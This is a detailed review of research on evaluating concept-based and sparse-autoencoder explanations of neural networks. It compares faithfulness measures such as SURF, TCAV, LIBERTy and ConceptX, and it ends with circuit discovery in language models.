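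One problem is that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "wheel" as the direction (1, 0) and "car" as (0.8, 0.6). An image with one unit of each has activations (1.8, 0.6). Subtracting the one unit of wheel leaves (0.8, 0.6), which still points largely towards wheel because the two directions overlap. Removing everything in the wheel direction leaves (0, 0.6), but this also removes most of what represented the car.

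The other problem is that a deletion, like greying out pixels, may produce activations unlike those of any real image. Kumar and Ahuja reject all deletion tests for this reason. Their objection is sound for earlier layers but not for deletions within the last layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so unusual activations can't make it change erratically.

### A measure that uses only what the reader sees

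A researcher can also check, without deleting anything, whether the network's output can be reproduced from the explanation. This requires a surrogate, a rule that computes an output from the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja argue that this rule should be as simple as possible, because it represents the reasoning a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction.

Earlier surrogates were far more complicated. The test that came with ICE rebuilds the full activations from the concepts and runs the network's last layer on them. ConceptSHAP, which looks for concepts that preserve the network's accuracy, trains a small extra network with about a million weights to rebuild the activations. A reader who sees a few concepts with importance scores can't do either of these computations. Such tests overrate an explanation because the surrogate performs computations that the explanation doesn't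 include. They also ignore the importance scores, so changing the order in which an explanation ranks its concepts wouldn't affect the result.

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), only multiplies and adds:

estimated logit for class i = Σₖ αᵢₖ · uᵢₖ

Here uᵢₖ is the amount of concept k in the image and αᵢₖ is its stated importance for class i. The last layer of a classifier works the same way, apart from a constant. It computes how far the activations extend in the direction of a class's weights, then multiplies the result by the length of the weight vector.

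SURF then reports two errors, averaged over images. The logit error is the mean absolute difference between the real and estimated logits across all classes. The probability error is

½ · Σᵢ | qᵢ − q̂ᵢ |

where qᵢ and q̂ᵢ are the probabilities that follow from the real and estimated logits. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation implies 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the error is 0.1, although both favour the same class.

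### Random concepts must score worse

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations of a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object. The first was exact because it used each class's own weights as its single concept. The second kept those concepts but gave them random importances, and the third made both random. A sound measure should give zero error for the exact explanation and more error as the randomness increases. The table gives the probability error under each measure.

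| Measure | Exact | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE's | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Only SURF passed. ICE's measure stayed at zero when the importances were random. ConceptSHAP's measure gave a large error for the exact explanation and a much smaller one for the random explanation, even though the logit error rose from 2 to 168.

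The exact explanation necessarily gets a perfect SURF score because it shares a formula with SURF. It is useless to a reader, because it amounts to saying that the network labels an image "zebra" when the activations point towards "zebra". The check shows that SURF responds to bad concepts and bad importances, but an explanation can score well without being informative.

### How the methods rank

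Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. CDISCO finds directions with a technique related to PCA. MCD lets each concept span several directions, and HU-MCD does the same with concepts from segmented images. The SAE had 505 latents, five for each class, and used five of them at a time. The last row repeats the random explanation from the check above, which had one concept per class.

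| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Top class preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random concepts | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Four of the seven methods had a larger logit error than random concepts. CRAFT and ICE still identified the network's top class most of the time, so their explanations contain information, but they are badly wrong about how strongly the network favours that class. The SAE also had the lowest errors on two other image classifiers, although its probability error on one of them was 0.567. When Kumar and Ahuja explained a network that estimates age from a photograph, the SAE's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average,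 while the network's own average error was 5.14 years.

The ranking is partly unfair to CRAFT and ICE because SURF treats importance scores as weights. CRAFT uses Sobol indices and ICE uses TCAV scores, and neither is in logit units. Suppose an image contains three units of peel, which add 6 to the logit, and two units of leaf, which add 2. The Sobol indices, 0.9 and 0.1, rank the two concepts correctly, but SURF estimates the logit as 3 · 0.9 + 2 · 0.1 = 2.9 instead of 8. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja instead used each direction's true effect on the logit as its importance.

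Units probably do not explain the whole problem. Rescaling all the importances by the same factor would not change how an explanation ranks the classes, yet CRAFT's ranking correlated with the network's at only 0.07, and the SAE's at 0.37. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that another cause is that most of the methods find a class's concepts only on images of that class, so those concepts describe other images poorly. Finding more concepts per class barely helped CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP or CDISCO, and sometimes made them worse.

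### Different example images, different explanations

Methods that start from named concepts depend on their example images even more directly. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene classifier twice, using labelled objects from two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. A simple linear explanation of "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but consisted of plaything and road with Pascal. They also labelled 123 neurons by the objects that activated them most, and 60 got very different labels from the two collections. For example, one neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

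For TCAV, the directions that the two collections gave for 32 concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet both sets of directions detected their concepts well. Given one image with the concept and one without, they ranked the image with the concept higher about 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal.

Two directions can both detect a concept and still give it different scores. Suppose two neurons respond equally to dogs, but only the first affects the logit. One collection of example images might yield the direction (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Both directions detect dogs perfectly, but the logit rises along the first and stays flat along the second, so dogs matter under TCAV only with the first collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections explain their result. For example,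 dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. The researchers recommend using example images that resemble the network's training data.

They also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they supposedly explain. All five top concepts for "bathroom", including toilet and bathtub, were harder for a linear classifier to recognise than "bathroom" itself. This counts against a simple account in which the network first finds a toilet and then infers a bathroom. Toilets may still matter, because a network can combine many weak cues into one reliable decision.

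### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the image

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from the input, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The second step is usually simple enough to follow exactly, but the explanation misleads if the model predicts a concept based on something else in the image.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out parts of bird photographs to test whether a concept's prediction depends on the body part it describes. Hiding that part changed the concept's predicted probability by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for hiding an unrelated part. In one photograph, the predicted tail colour stayed the same when the tail was hidden, which Raman and colleagues attribute to the model inferring the colour from the bird's head and body. The two averages were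 further apart for objects in everyday scenes, at 0.144 and 0.095 respectively.

A model can reasonably predict the colour of a bird's tail from the rest of the bird if their colours usually match. But the score for "tail colour" then reflects the whole bird. Madsen and colleagues had this kind of error in mind when they required the human description of a concept to be accurate.

Concept predictions can depend on irrelevant pixels even when the concepts are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues made simple images in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently of the others. A seven-layer model predicted every concept correctly. Masking a shape changed the prediction for that shape by 0.500, and masking a different shape changed it by only 0.052, which is the desired pattern. Yet deliberately chosen changes to pixels elsewhere could shift a prediction by 1.000, the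 maximum. Such changes may not resemble anything in a real dataset, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary images than the masking results for birds.

Newer designs had mixed results. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of one number, reduced the effect of the deliberate changes to 0.724. But in these models, masking an unrelated shape had almost as much effect as masking the right one (0.355 against 0.380). Training on more varied combinations of concepts made predictions depend less on unrelated concepts.

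### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAEs need no example images for each concept, and they did best under SURF on most tasks. Several studies have tested whether their latents reflect what a network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A separate language model described each latent from text that activated it, and the researchers scored each description by how well it identified the tokens that activated the latent.

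In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones, especially for the larger models. When the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that random networks score well because they still give each word a consistent pattern of activations, so a latent can respond to a single word and get an accurate description.

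In trained networks, however, a latent's activity spread over a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random networks it stayed concentrated on one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores miss how abstract a latent is, and acknowledge that some latents clearly come from learned computation. They also cite earlier work in which SAEs found considerably more structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones.

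### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One baseline fixed the latents' directions at random and trained the rest of the SAE. Another let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. A third randomised the part that determines which inputs activate a latent, except for a threshold.

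The table shows results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. The probing column gives the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept, such as sentiment, from a single latent. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score is high if changing latents alters one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
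|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The automated descriptions scored almost the same for the trained SAE (0.90) as for the one with directions near a random start (0.88). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these measures do not guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not a rejection of SAEs.

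The headline figures make the baselines look closer to the trained SAEs than they are, because the figures compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across two language models and several types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

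The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still learn to have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a different direction. Two random directions in a layer of 2,304 neurons typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start almost never has a similarity of at least 0.8 to any particular feature, but a latent can respond to a feature at a lower similarity.

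Their experiment with artificial data tests recovery more directly, because the true directions are known. They combined 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

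These percentages count every direction equally, however rare. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The three weaker SAEs therefore missed a great deal, but TopK may have missed mostly directions that rarely occur. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, another type of SAE, recovered three of the 3,200 directions and still explained about 67% of the variance.

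*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also found that SAE training recovers useful structure. On a problem with known answers, a slower method initialized with a TopK SAE's directions improved its recovery score from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. With random directions, it began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

### Networks that compute through their concepts

One response to these problems is to build a network that makes its predictions from the extracted concepts, so that nobody has to estimate whether it uses them. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, do this for image classifiers. They start with a B-cos network, whose units compute

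output = (w·x) · |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹

Here w is a list of weights with length 1, and B is a constant. For any given input, the cosine factor is just a number, so the unit's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. A stack of such layers is a weighted sum too. The researchers then insert an SAE without constant terms at one or more layers, and later layers receive only the activations that it rebuilds. Each logit is therefore exactly a sum of contributions from the latents:

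logit = Σₖ wₖ(u) · uₖ

The amount of latent k is uₖ, and its weight wₖ(u) depends on the amounts of all the latents. We can trace each latent back to the pixels with the same arithmetic.

The classes share latents, which helps explain mistakes. When one of these networks labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", the explanation showed that latents for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits.

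Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, each one may not equal the effect of removing the part it is assigned to. For example, suppose a single B-cos unit with w = (1, 0) and B = 2 receives the input (3, 4). Then w·x is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8, all of it credited to the first number. The second number contributes nothing, but setting it to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. Deletion tests are therefore still informative for these networks, despite Kumar and Ahuja's objections.

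Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted latents in order of contribution on 400 ImageNet photographs. This lowered both the top logit and the accuracy faster than ordering the latents by gradients or Sobol indices, and the advantage was largest in earlier layers. At one early layer, accuracy dropped sharply after only a few deletions because a handful of latents were active on every image. When the researchers protected those latents from deletion, ordering by contribution still worked best. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the Sobol indices because, with thousands of latents, the researchers could run only 4 sampling designs per image, compared with CRAFT's 32.

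Accuracy drops by less than 3% on ImageNet compared with the original B-cos networks, and by less than 1% on bird photographs. Processing 50,000 images took 108 to 112 seconds instead of 104. A larger drawback is that the explanation describes the new network, so it does not help someone who needs to explain an ordinary network already in use. The method also does not ensure that people can understand the latents, and participants in a user study rated some of them poorly.

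### Which premise is weakest

The tests cast the most doubt on the assumption that extraction methods recover the directions a network uses. Different image collections for the same concept can give nearly unrelated directions, and a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct most of the activations while missing nearly all of the true directions.

The results are weaker evidence against the claim that decisions depend on shared directions. That claim is true by construction in the last layer, so the poor SURF scores there reflect the chosen concepts and importances. FaCT makes the claim true of earlier layers too, but only in networks built for the purpose. For earlier layers of ordinary networks, the evidence for the claim still comes largely from deletion tests.

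The finding that shared directions exist also holds up, but it is weaker evidence of what a network has learned. Heap and colleagues found that random networks, which had learned nothing, also had directions that responded consistently across many texts. A latent that means the same thing on thousands of inputs may therefore reflect the inputs rather than anything the network learned. Only an intervention on the trained network can show whether its output depends on that latent.

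## Studies that compare both levels on one model

A few studies have intervened on a single model and compared the measured effects with both local and global scores. These studies give more direct evidence about the claims on scope, size and vocabulary than a comparison of a saliency map with a class-wide concept score. However, few of them change only one thing at a time.

### What a fair comparison keeps the same

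Suppose someone wants to know whether averaging scores over many inputs makes them more faithful. The two sets of scores should differ only in the averaging, so the comparison has to control several other things:

- The output. Both explanations should explain the same number, and the test should measure that number.
- The candidate units. An explanation that ranks only the latents active on an input can't make the mistake of choosing an inactive one, whereas an explanation that ranks all latents can.
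- The intervention. Masking a word and erasing a direction in the activations are different changes, and a score can predict the effect of one but not the other.
- The number of units changed. Removing ten words from a prompt usually alters the response more than removing five, however well someone chose the five.
- A random control. Shuffling the scores among the same candidates shows how well an explanation can do by luck. With four candidates, a random order puts the right one in the top two half of the time. With 40 candidates, it does so 5% of the time.

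Madsen and colleagues set conditions for faithfulness that depend on the intervention, and they distinguish changes to the input from changes to internal variables. They want edits to a concept to stay within the range of values the model normally produces. A token score that passes a masking test therefore meets different conditions from a concept score that passes an editing test.

Local and global explanations can be made comparable by deriving both from the same quantity. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) derives both from the probability of sufficiency, which is roughly the chance that changing a concept would be enough to change the prediction. Bjøru and colleagues tried this on classifiers of celebrity photographs. They stress that people must interpret an explanation in the context in which it was generated.

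### One sentence against an average of 2,000

Xie and Al-Moubayed, whose results for averaged scores appeared earlier, also compared those averages with scores for single sentences. Their SAE splits the activations at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 32,768 latents. A linear probe predicts the sentiment of a film review from all of them, and a small nonlinear probe uses 116. The local score of a latent is its SHAP value for one sentence, and the global score is the mean SHAP value over 2,000 sentences, with signs kept. The comparison works like this:

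1. For a given sentence, list the 20 latents with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest global scores, ignoring signs.
2. Set each listed latent to zero, one at a time, and record the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".
3. Compute the rank correlation of these changes with the local scores and with the global scores.
4. Repeat for 100 sentences and average the correlations.

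Both sets of scores are therefore tested on the same latents and the same interventions. The importance comparison uses the sizes of scores and effects, while the direction comparison uses their signed values. The table shows the results for all listed latents and for only those active in the sentence.

| | All listed, local | All listed, averaged | Active only, local | Active only, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
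| Importance, linear probe | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Importance, nonlinear probe | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Direction, linear probe | 0.135 | −0.158 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Direction, nonlinear probe | 0.102 | −0.239 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Across all listed latents, local scores ranked importance better than averaged scores for all 100 sentences. But much of this advantage comes from inactive latents. On a typical sentence, only 23 of the 116 latents that the nonlinear probe uses are active, and removing an inactive latent changes nothing. Local scores are usually small for inactive latents, whereas averaged scores are the same for every sentence.

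The way step 1 builds the list makes this worse. Suppose it contains four latents:

| Latent | Active here | Effect of removal | Local score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| B | no | 0 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| C | yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| D | yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Latents A and B are on the list because of their averaged scores, and C and D because of their local scores. The local scores have a rank correlation of 0.95 with the effects, and the averaged scores have one of −0.74. But both scores rank C above D, so they are equally good at ranking the two latents that could have had an effect.

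Among active latents, the averaged and local scores did not differ statistically significantly with the linear probe. With the nonlinear probe, the averaged scores were clearly better, and the local scores did better on only 27% of sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that averaging preserves information about which latents are consistently important. This comparison is the best evidence so far for the claim about scope, since both sets of scores use the same units and vocabulary, but it covers only importance, on one task and one small model.

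The comparison over all latents also has some value, because someone explaining a particular sentence needs to know which latents are off. They could get that from the activations without computing SHAP values, and then rank the active latents by their averaged scores. The local scores contain a little more information than this, because they still correlated with the effects at 0.18 and 0.15 after the researchers controlled for how strongly each latent was active.

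The share of listed latents that were active explained only 2% of the variation in the local advantage from sentence to sentence with the linear probe, and 8% with the nonlinear one. This does not rule out the explanation about inactive latents, because they could still produce a large average gap if they hurt the averaged scores by a similar amount on every sentence.

### Why the averages had the wrong signs

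Among active latents, local scores still predicted direction better than averaged scores did, on 88% of sentences with the linear probe and 92% with the nonlinear one. But their correlation with the signed effects was only 0.09 to 0.14, so they barely predict whether removing a latent will raise or lower the preference for "wonderful". Most of the gap arises because the averaged scores tended to predict the wrong direction.

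For the linear probe, the sign of an averaged SHAP value is mostly due to chance. Suppose a latent has a weight of 2 and a mean activation of 0.50 over the 2,000 sentences and 0.53 over the 100 background sentences. Its averaged SHAP value is −0.06, even though the latent raises the probe's output whenever it is active. With different samples, the value could easily have been positive.

The same averaged scores also apply to all 100 sentences, so an unlucky set of signs counts against them in every one. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹⁶, reflect how consistent the gap is across sentences. They don't show that a different background sample would produce the same gap.

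Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys directional information, which is fair for averages of signed SHAP values but not for global scores in general. The linear probe's raw weights are also global, and they correlated with direction at 0.41 in the earlier tests on averaged effects. Comparing these weights with the effects in single sentences would have been a stronger test.

As noted earlier, the scores explain a probe, while the interventions measure changes in GPT-2's own output. This mismatch affects both local and averaged scores. It probably doesn't explain the differences between them, but it limits how well either can do.

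Local and averaged scores performed more similarly in a test with known edits. The researchers added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to 100 neutral sentences and checked whether the scores identified the latents whose activations changed. Both kinds of score were higher for a changed latent than for an unchanged one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Local scores were somewhat better at ranking latents by their share of the edit's effect, with a correlation of 0.54 against 0.46 for averaged scores. When the edit instead deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, both were close to guessing at identifying the changed latents. The researchers suspect that deletion spreads small changes over many latents.

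### Counterfactual texts from a causal model

LIBERTy, the benchmark by Toker and colleagues, evaluates explanations that assign effects to named concepts such as age or education. It has three datasets, one each for predicting workplace violence from interviews with nurses, predicting a disease from patients' descriptions of symptoms, and rating job applicants from their personal statements. The texts average over 300 words.

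Each dataset starts from a causal model in which some concepts influence others. For nurses, age influences years of experience through the equation

experience = round(0.8 · age + noise)

where both concepts are coded 0, 1 or 2. The benchmark then creates a pair of texts as follows:

1. Draw the noise and compute the value of every concept. If age is 1 (34 to 44 years) and the noise is 0.1, experience is 1 (10 to 19 years).
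2. Choose a template based on a real kind of text, and a persona with a few personal details.
3. Have GPT-4o write the text from the concepts, template and persona, always choosing the most likely next token so that chance plays no part.
4. Change one concept and recompute the others with the same noise. If age becomes 2 (46 to 55 years), experience rises to 2 (20 to 25 years).
5. Have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and persona.

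The individual effect of the change is the difference between a model's predictions for the two texts. It includes the effects of any other concepts that changed as a result. In the dataset of job applicants, for example, gender influences the rating only through concepts such as education and work experience. A model that doesn't use any mention of gender could still show an effect of gender, and an explanation that correctly gave those mentions no weight would score lower.

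The texts also don't always express the intended concepts. Human readers could identify or infer 94% of the concept values on average, but only 85% of those in the applicants' statements.

### How the methods ranked in LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three of them (DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model) on the tasks and only prompted the other two (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o). The most successful methods used matching. To estimate the effect of a higher level of education on one applicant, matching finds the three most similar statements from applicants with that education and compares the model's predictions for them with its prediction for the original applicant. These methods differ in how they measure similarity.

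Other methods erase the concept from the model's activations or use a language model to rewrite the text. The benchmark also includes ConceptSHAP with TCAV directions, but only for global explanations. The table shows order-faithfulness, the share of comparisons in which the explanation puts two effects in the right order. A random order would score about 0.5, although the benchmark doesn't include one as a control.

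| Method | Local, average | Global, violence | Global, disease | Global, applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Matching, predicted concepts | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Concept erasure | 0.46 | – | 0.62 | – |
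| ConceptSHAP with TCAV | – | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The global results were broadly similar to the local ones, and matching methods were ahead. The researchers tested erasure only on the disease data and the three trained models, but the gap is even larger there, with the best matching method averaging 0.79 locally. Methods using concept directions in the activations did worse than those that compared whole texts. This is evidence against the claim about vocabulary, at least for these ways of finding and scoring directions.

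The best method may have had an advantage because it measures similarity with a version of DeBERTa trained on the same task. It got its highest local score, 0.88, when it explained the DeBERTa model, and averaged only 0.58 for Llama. On the nurses' interviews, Llama responded to all seven concepts almost equally, so there was little difference for any method to rank.

Rewriting had been the best method on CEBaB, the set of restaurant reviews edited by people. Toker and colleagues think it did well there because language models and people make similar small edits, while LIBERTy regenerates the whole text from a causal model. The ranking of methods changed with the intervention. They may have slightly understated how well rewriting performs, because the prompt in their main comparison scored 0.54 in a preliminary test on three models, while another scored 0.58.

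For each dataset, the researchers also listed the three most important concepts for one of the models. Every method missed at least one of these concepts on at least one dataset. The best matching method found all three for the disease data but missed the nurse's department in the violence data and race in the applicants' statements.

### Why 0.74 and 0.86 are on different scales

Local and global order-faithfulness compare different things, so the table does not show that global explanations are more faithful, even though the best method's scores are higher in every global column.

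The local measure compares specific changes, such as two different changes in education, for one text and one possible prediction at a time, and it takes the sign of each effect into account. For the global measure, the benchmark averages the effect of each change over many texts, adds up the absolute values of these averages across all possible predictions, and then averages over all changes to a concept. The result is one positive number per concept.

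Suppose changing education raises the probability of a top rating by 0.3 and changing age lowers it by 0.1. A method that gets both signs backwards reports −0.3 and +0.1. The local ranking compares these effects with their signs, so it wrongly puts age above education, while the global ranking compares them by size alone and correctly puts education first. A method could therefore score zero on the local measure and perfectly on the global one without any averaging of errors.

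The global measure also compares only seven concepts, which form 21 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes a model's score by about 0.05. A random order would typically score within 0.16 of 0.5, so erasure's average of 0.62 over three models is weak evidence that it works.

LIBERTy could support a fairer comparison of local and global explanations. Its pairs of texts give the effect of a change on each text, so someone could predict the average effect for every text and compare the error with that of the local methods.

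### Changing the formula for a concept score

Schrouff and colleagues kept TCAV's concept directions but replaced its count of positive slopes with a score based on Integrated Gradients. The score multiplies how far the image is from the baseline in the concept's direction by the average slope along the path between them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for orientation and one for colour, and the output is 5·a₁ + 0.01·a₂. Both slopes are positive on every image, so TCAV gives orientation and colour the maximum score of 1. For an image with activations (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the integrated scores are 5 and 0.01.

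TCAV again overrated colour on bar images like those Goyal and colleagues had used. Its scores for colour were significant in two of three layers, although recolouring a bar changed the predicted probability by only 0.001 on average. The integrated scores were close to zero for colour and about ±0.5 for orientation.

The researchers then used photographs of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, so that each concept was relevant to only one of them. For each concept, they took its class-wide score in the network where it was relevant and subtracted its score in the other network. With TCAV, the ideal difference is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. At the last layer of ResNet-50, the median difference was 1 for two of six concepts and at most 0.06 for the other four. With integrated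 scores, where a larger difference is better, the median was between 0.73 and 0.92.

Those figures depend heavily on the baseline. With a black image, the differences were only 0.15 to 0.21. The higher figures come from a baseline made by subtracting 100 times the concept's direction from the activations. The integrated score then equals the drop in output that this edit causes, so it can be computed without estimating the slope. But such a large edit may produce activations unlike those of any real image, and Schrouff and colleagues note that a large enough edit makes every direction look relevant.

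Scope, unit size and vocabulary were the same for both kinds of class-wide score in these tests, so the improvement came from the formula.

One study varied the scope of explanations for 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners, who predicted whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". People without an explanation were right 69% of the time, people with global concept scores 65%, and people who also saw the local scores for each image 82%. No group saw only local scores, so the study can't show whether global scores helped once people had the local ones.

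The local scores may also have revealed the answer. One test image showed a cross between a donkey and a zebra. The network did not label it "zebra", and all the concept scores were zero. Participants could learn to answer "no" whenever the scores were near zero, without learning anything about how the network uses stripes. The researchers acknowledge that asking about individual images may not be a good test of global explanations.

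### Scoring only the words that carry meaning

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduces ConceptX and compares it with TokenSHAP. Both methods take one prompt, remove different combinations of words, and measure how similar each new response is to the original. A word's score is the average similarity with the word present minus the average similarity without it. TokenSHAP scores every token, while ConceptX scores only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and skips words such as "the" and "of".

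The "concepts" in ConceptX are single words in the prompt, not directions inside the model. ConceptX therefore changes which units can receive a score, but not their scope, size or vocabulary. Some versions also replace words instead of removing them. One version removes words, as TokenSHAP does, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the choice of candidate words.

Amara and colleagues tested the scores on three language models by keeping only the highest-scoring words in a prompt, replacing the rest with ellipses, and comparing the new response with the original one. ConceptX and TokenSHAP did about equally well with up to half of the words kept, and ConceptX did better with more.

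The instruction "Explain the process of mitosis in 200 words" shows why. Four of its eight words are content words: "Explain", "process", "mitosis" and "words". ConceptX adds these four before the others, so it has all of them by the halfway point, while TokenSHAP may still be missing some. Amara and colleagues offer the same explanation. If it is right, the advantage comes from putting content words first rather than from scoring them more accurately. A baseline that added the content words in random order before the other words would have tested this, but their random baseline shuffles all the words together.

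The same gap affects the gender bias test, which uses prompts such as "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." ConceptX ranked the gender word in the top two in over half of cases, and TokenSHAP in fewer than 10%. That prompt has four content words, so a random ranking would put "woman" in the top two half the time. The chance would be lower for longer prompts.

Leaving out function words can also make the results worse. In another test, the researchers removed the highest-scoring word from film-review sentences and measured how much the predicted sentiment changed. A larger change indicates a better attribution.

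| Model | Random word | TokenSHAP | ConceptX, with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.132 | 0.333 | 0.281 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.133 | 0.348 | 0.291 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.133 | 0.236 | 0.247 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.135 | 0.128 | 0.180 |

TokenSHAP did better on two of the four models. Amara and colleagues think these models rely more on words such as "not" and "no", which ConceptX cannot score. However, a separate sentiment classifier measured the changes, so the test doesn't directly show what each language model relied on.

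ConceptX did better at finding words that triggered harmful responses from Mistral 7B. The attacks originally succeeded 46% of the time. Removing ConceptX's top word reduced this to 24%, compared with 31% for TokenSHAP's top word and 38% for a random word. A random content word would again have been a fairer control.

### What each study varied

| Study | Scope | Unit size | Vocabulary | Result |
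|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | varied | same | same | Averages ranked active latents at least as well by importance; local scores did better on direction |
| Toker and colleagues | both, but with different measures | same | varied between methods | Comparing texts beat using concept directions |
| Schrouff and colleagues, synthetic images | same | same | same | A better formula made class-wide scores more faithful |
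| Schrouff and colleagues, user study | local scores added | same | same | People predicted the network better, perhaps because the scores revealed its answer |
| Amara and colleagues | same | same, fewer candidates | same | Equal up to half the words and better beyond; mixed on sentiment |

No study in the table varied the size of the units, even though two of the methods have "concept" in their names. Butler and colleagues added combinations of features while explaining the same inputs, so their test remains the more direct evidence on size.

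## Circuits found on one prompt and on many prompts

Researchers can also compare local and global explanations by studying circuits, because the same method can find a circuit for one prompt or for thousands. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers identify as carrying out a task. In a language model, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input, so it is connected to every component after it. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections.

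### How researchers find a circuit

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use subject–verb agreement as an example. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Write a pair of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the right answer, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table".
2. Choose an output that measures the task. Here it is the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural verbs.
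3. Score each connection by how much this output would change if the connection carried its value from the altered prompt.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts and average each connection's scores.
5. Keep the connections with the largest average scores, ignoring signs.
6. To test the circuit, run the original prompt while holding all other connections at their values from the altered prompt.

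Measuring every score in step 3 exactly would take at least one model run per connection. A popular method called EAP-IG instead estimates all the scores together by applying Integrated Gradients to the connections, with the altered prompt as the baseline.

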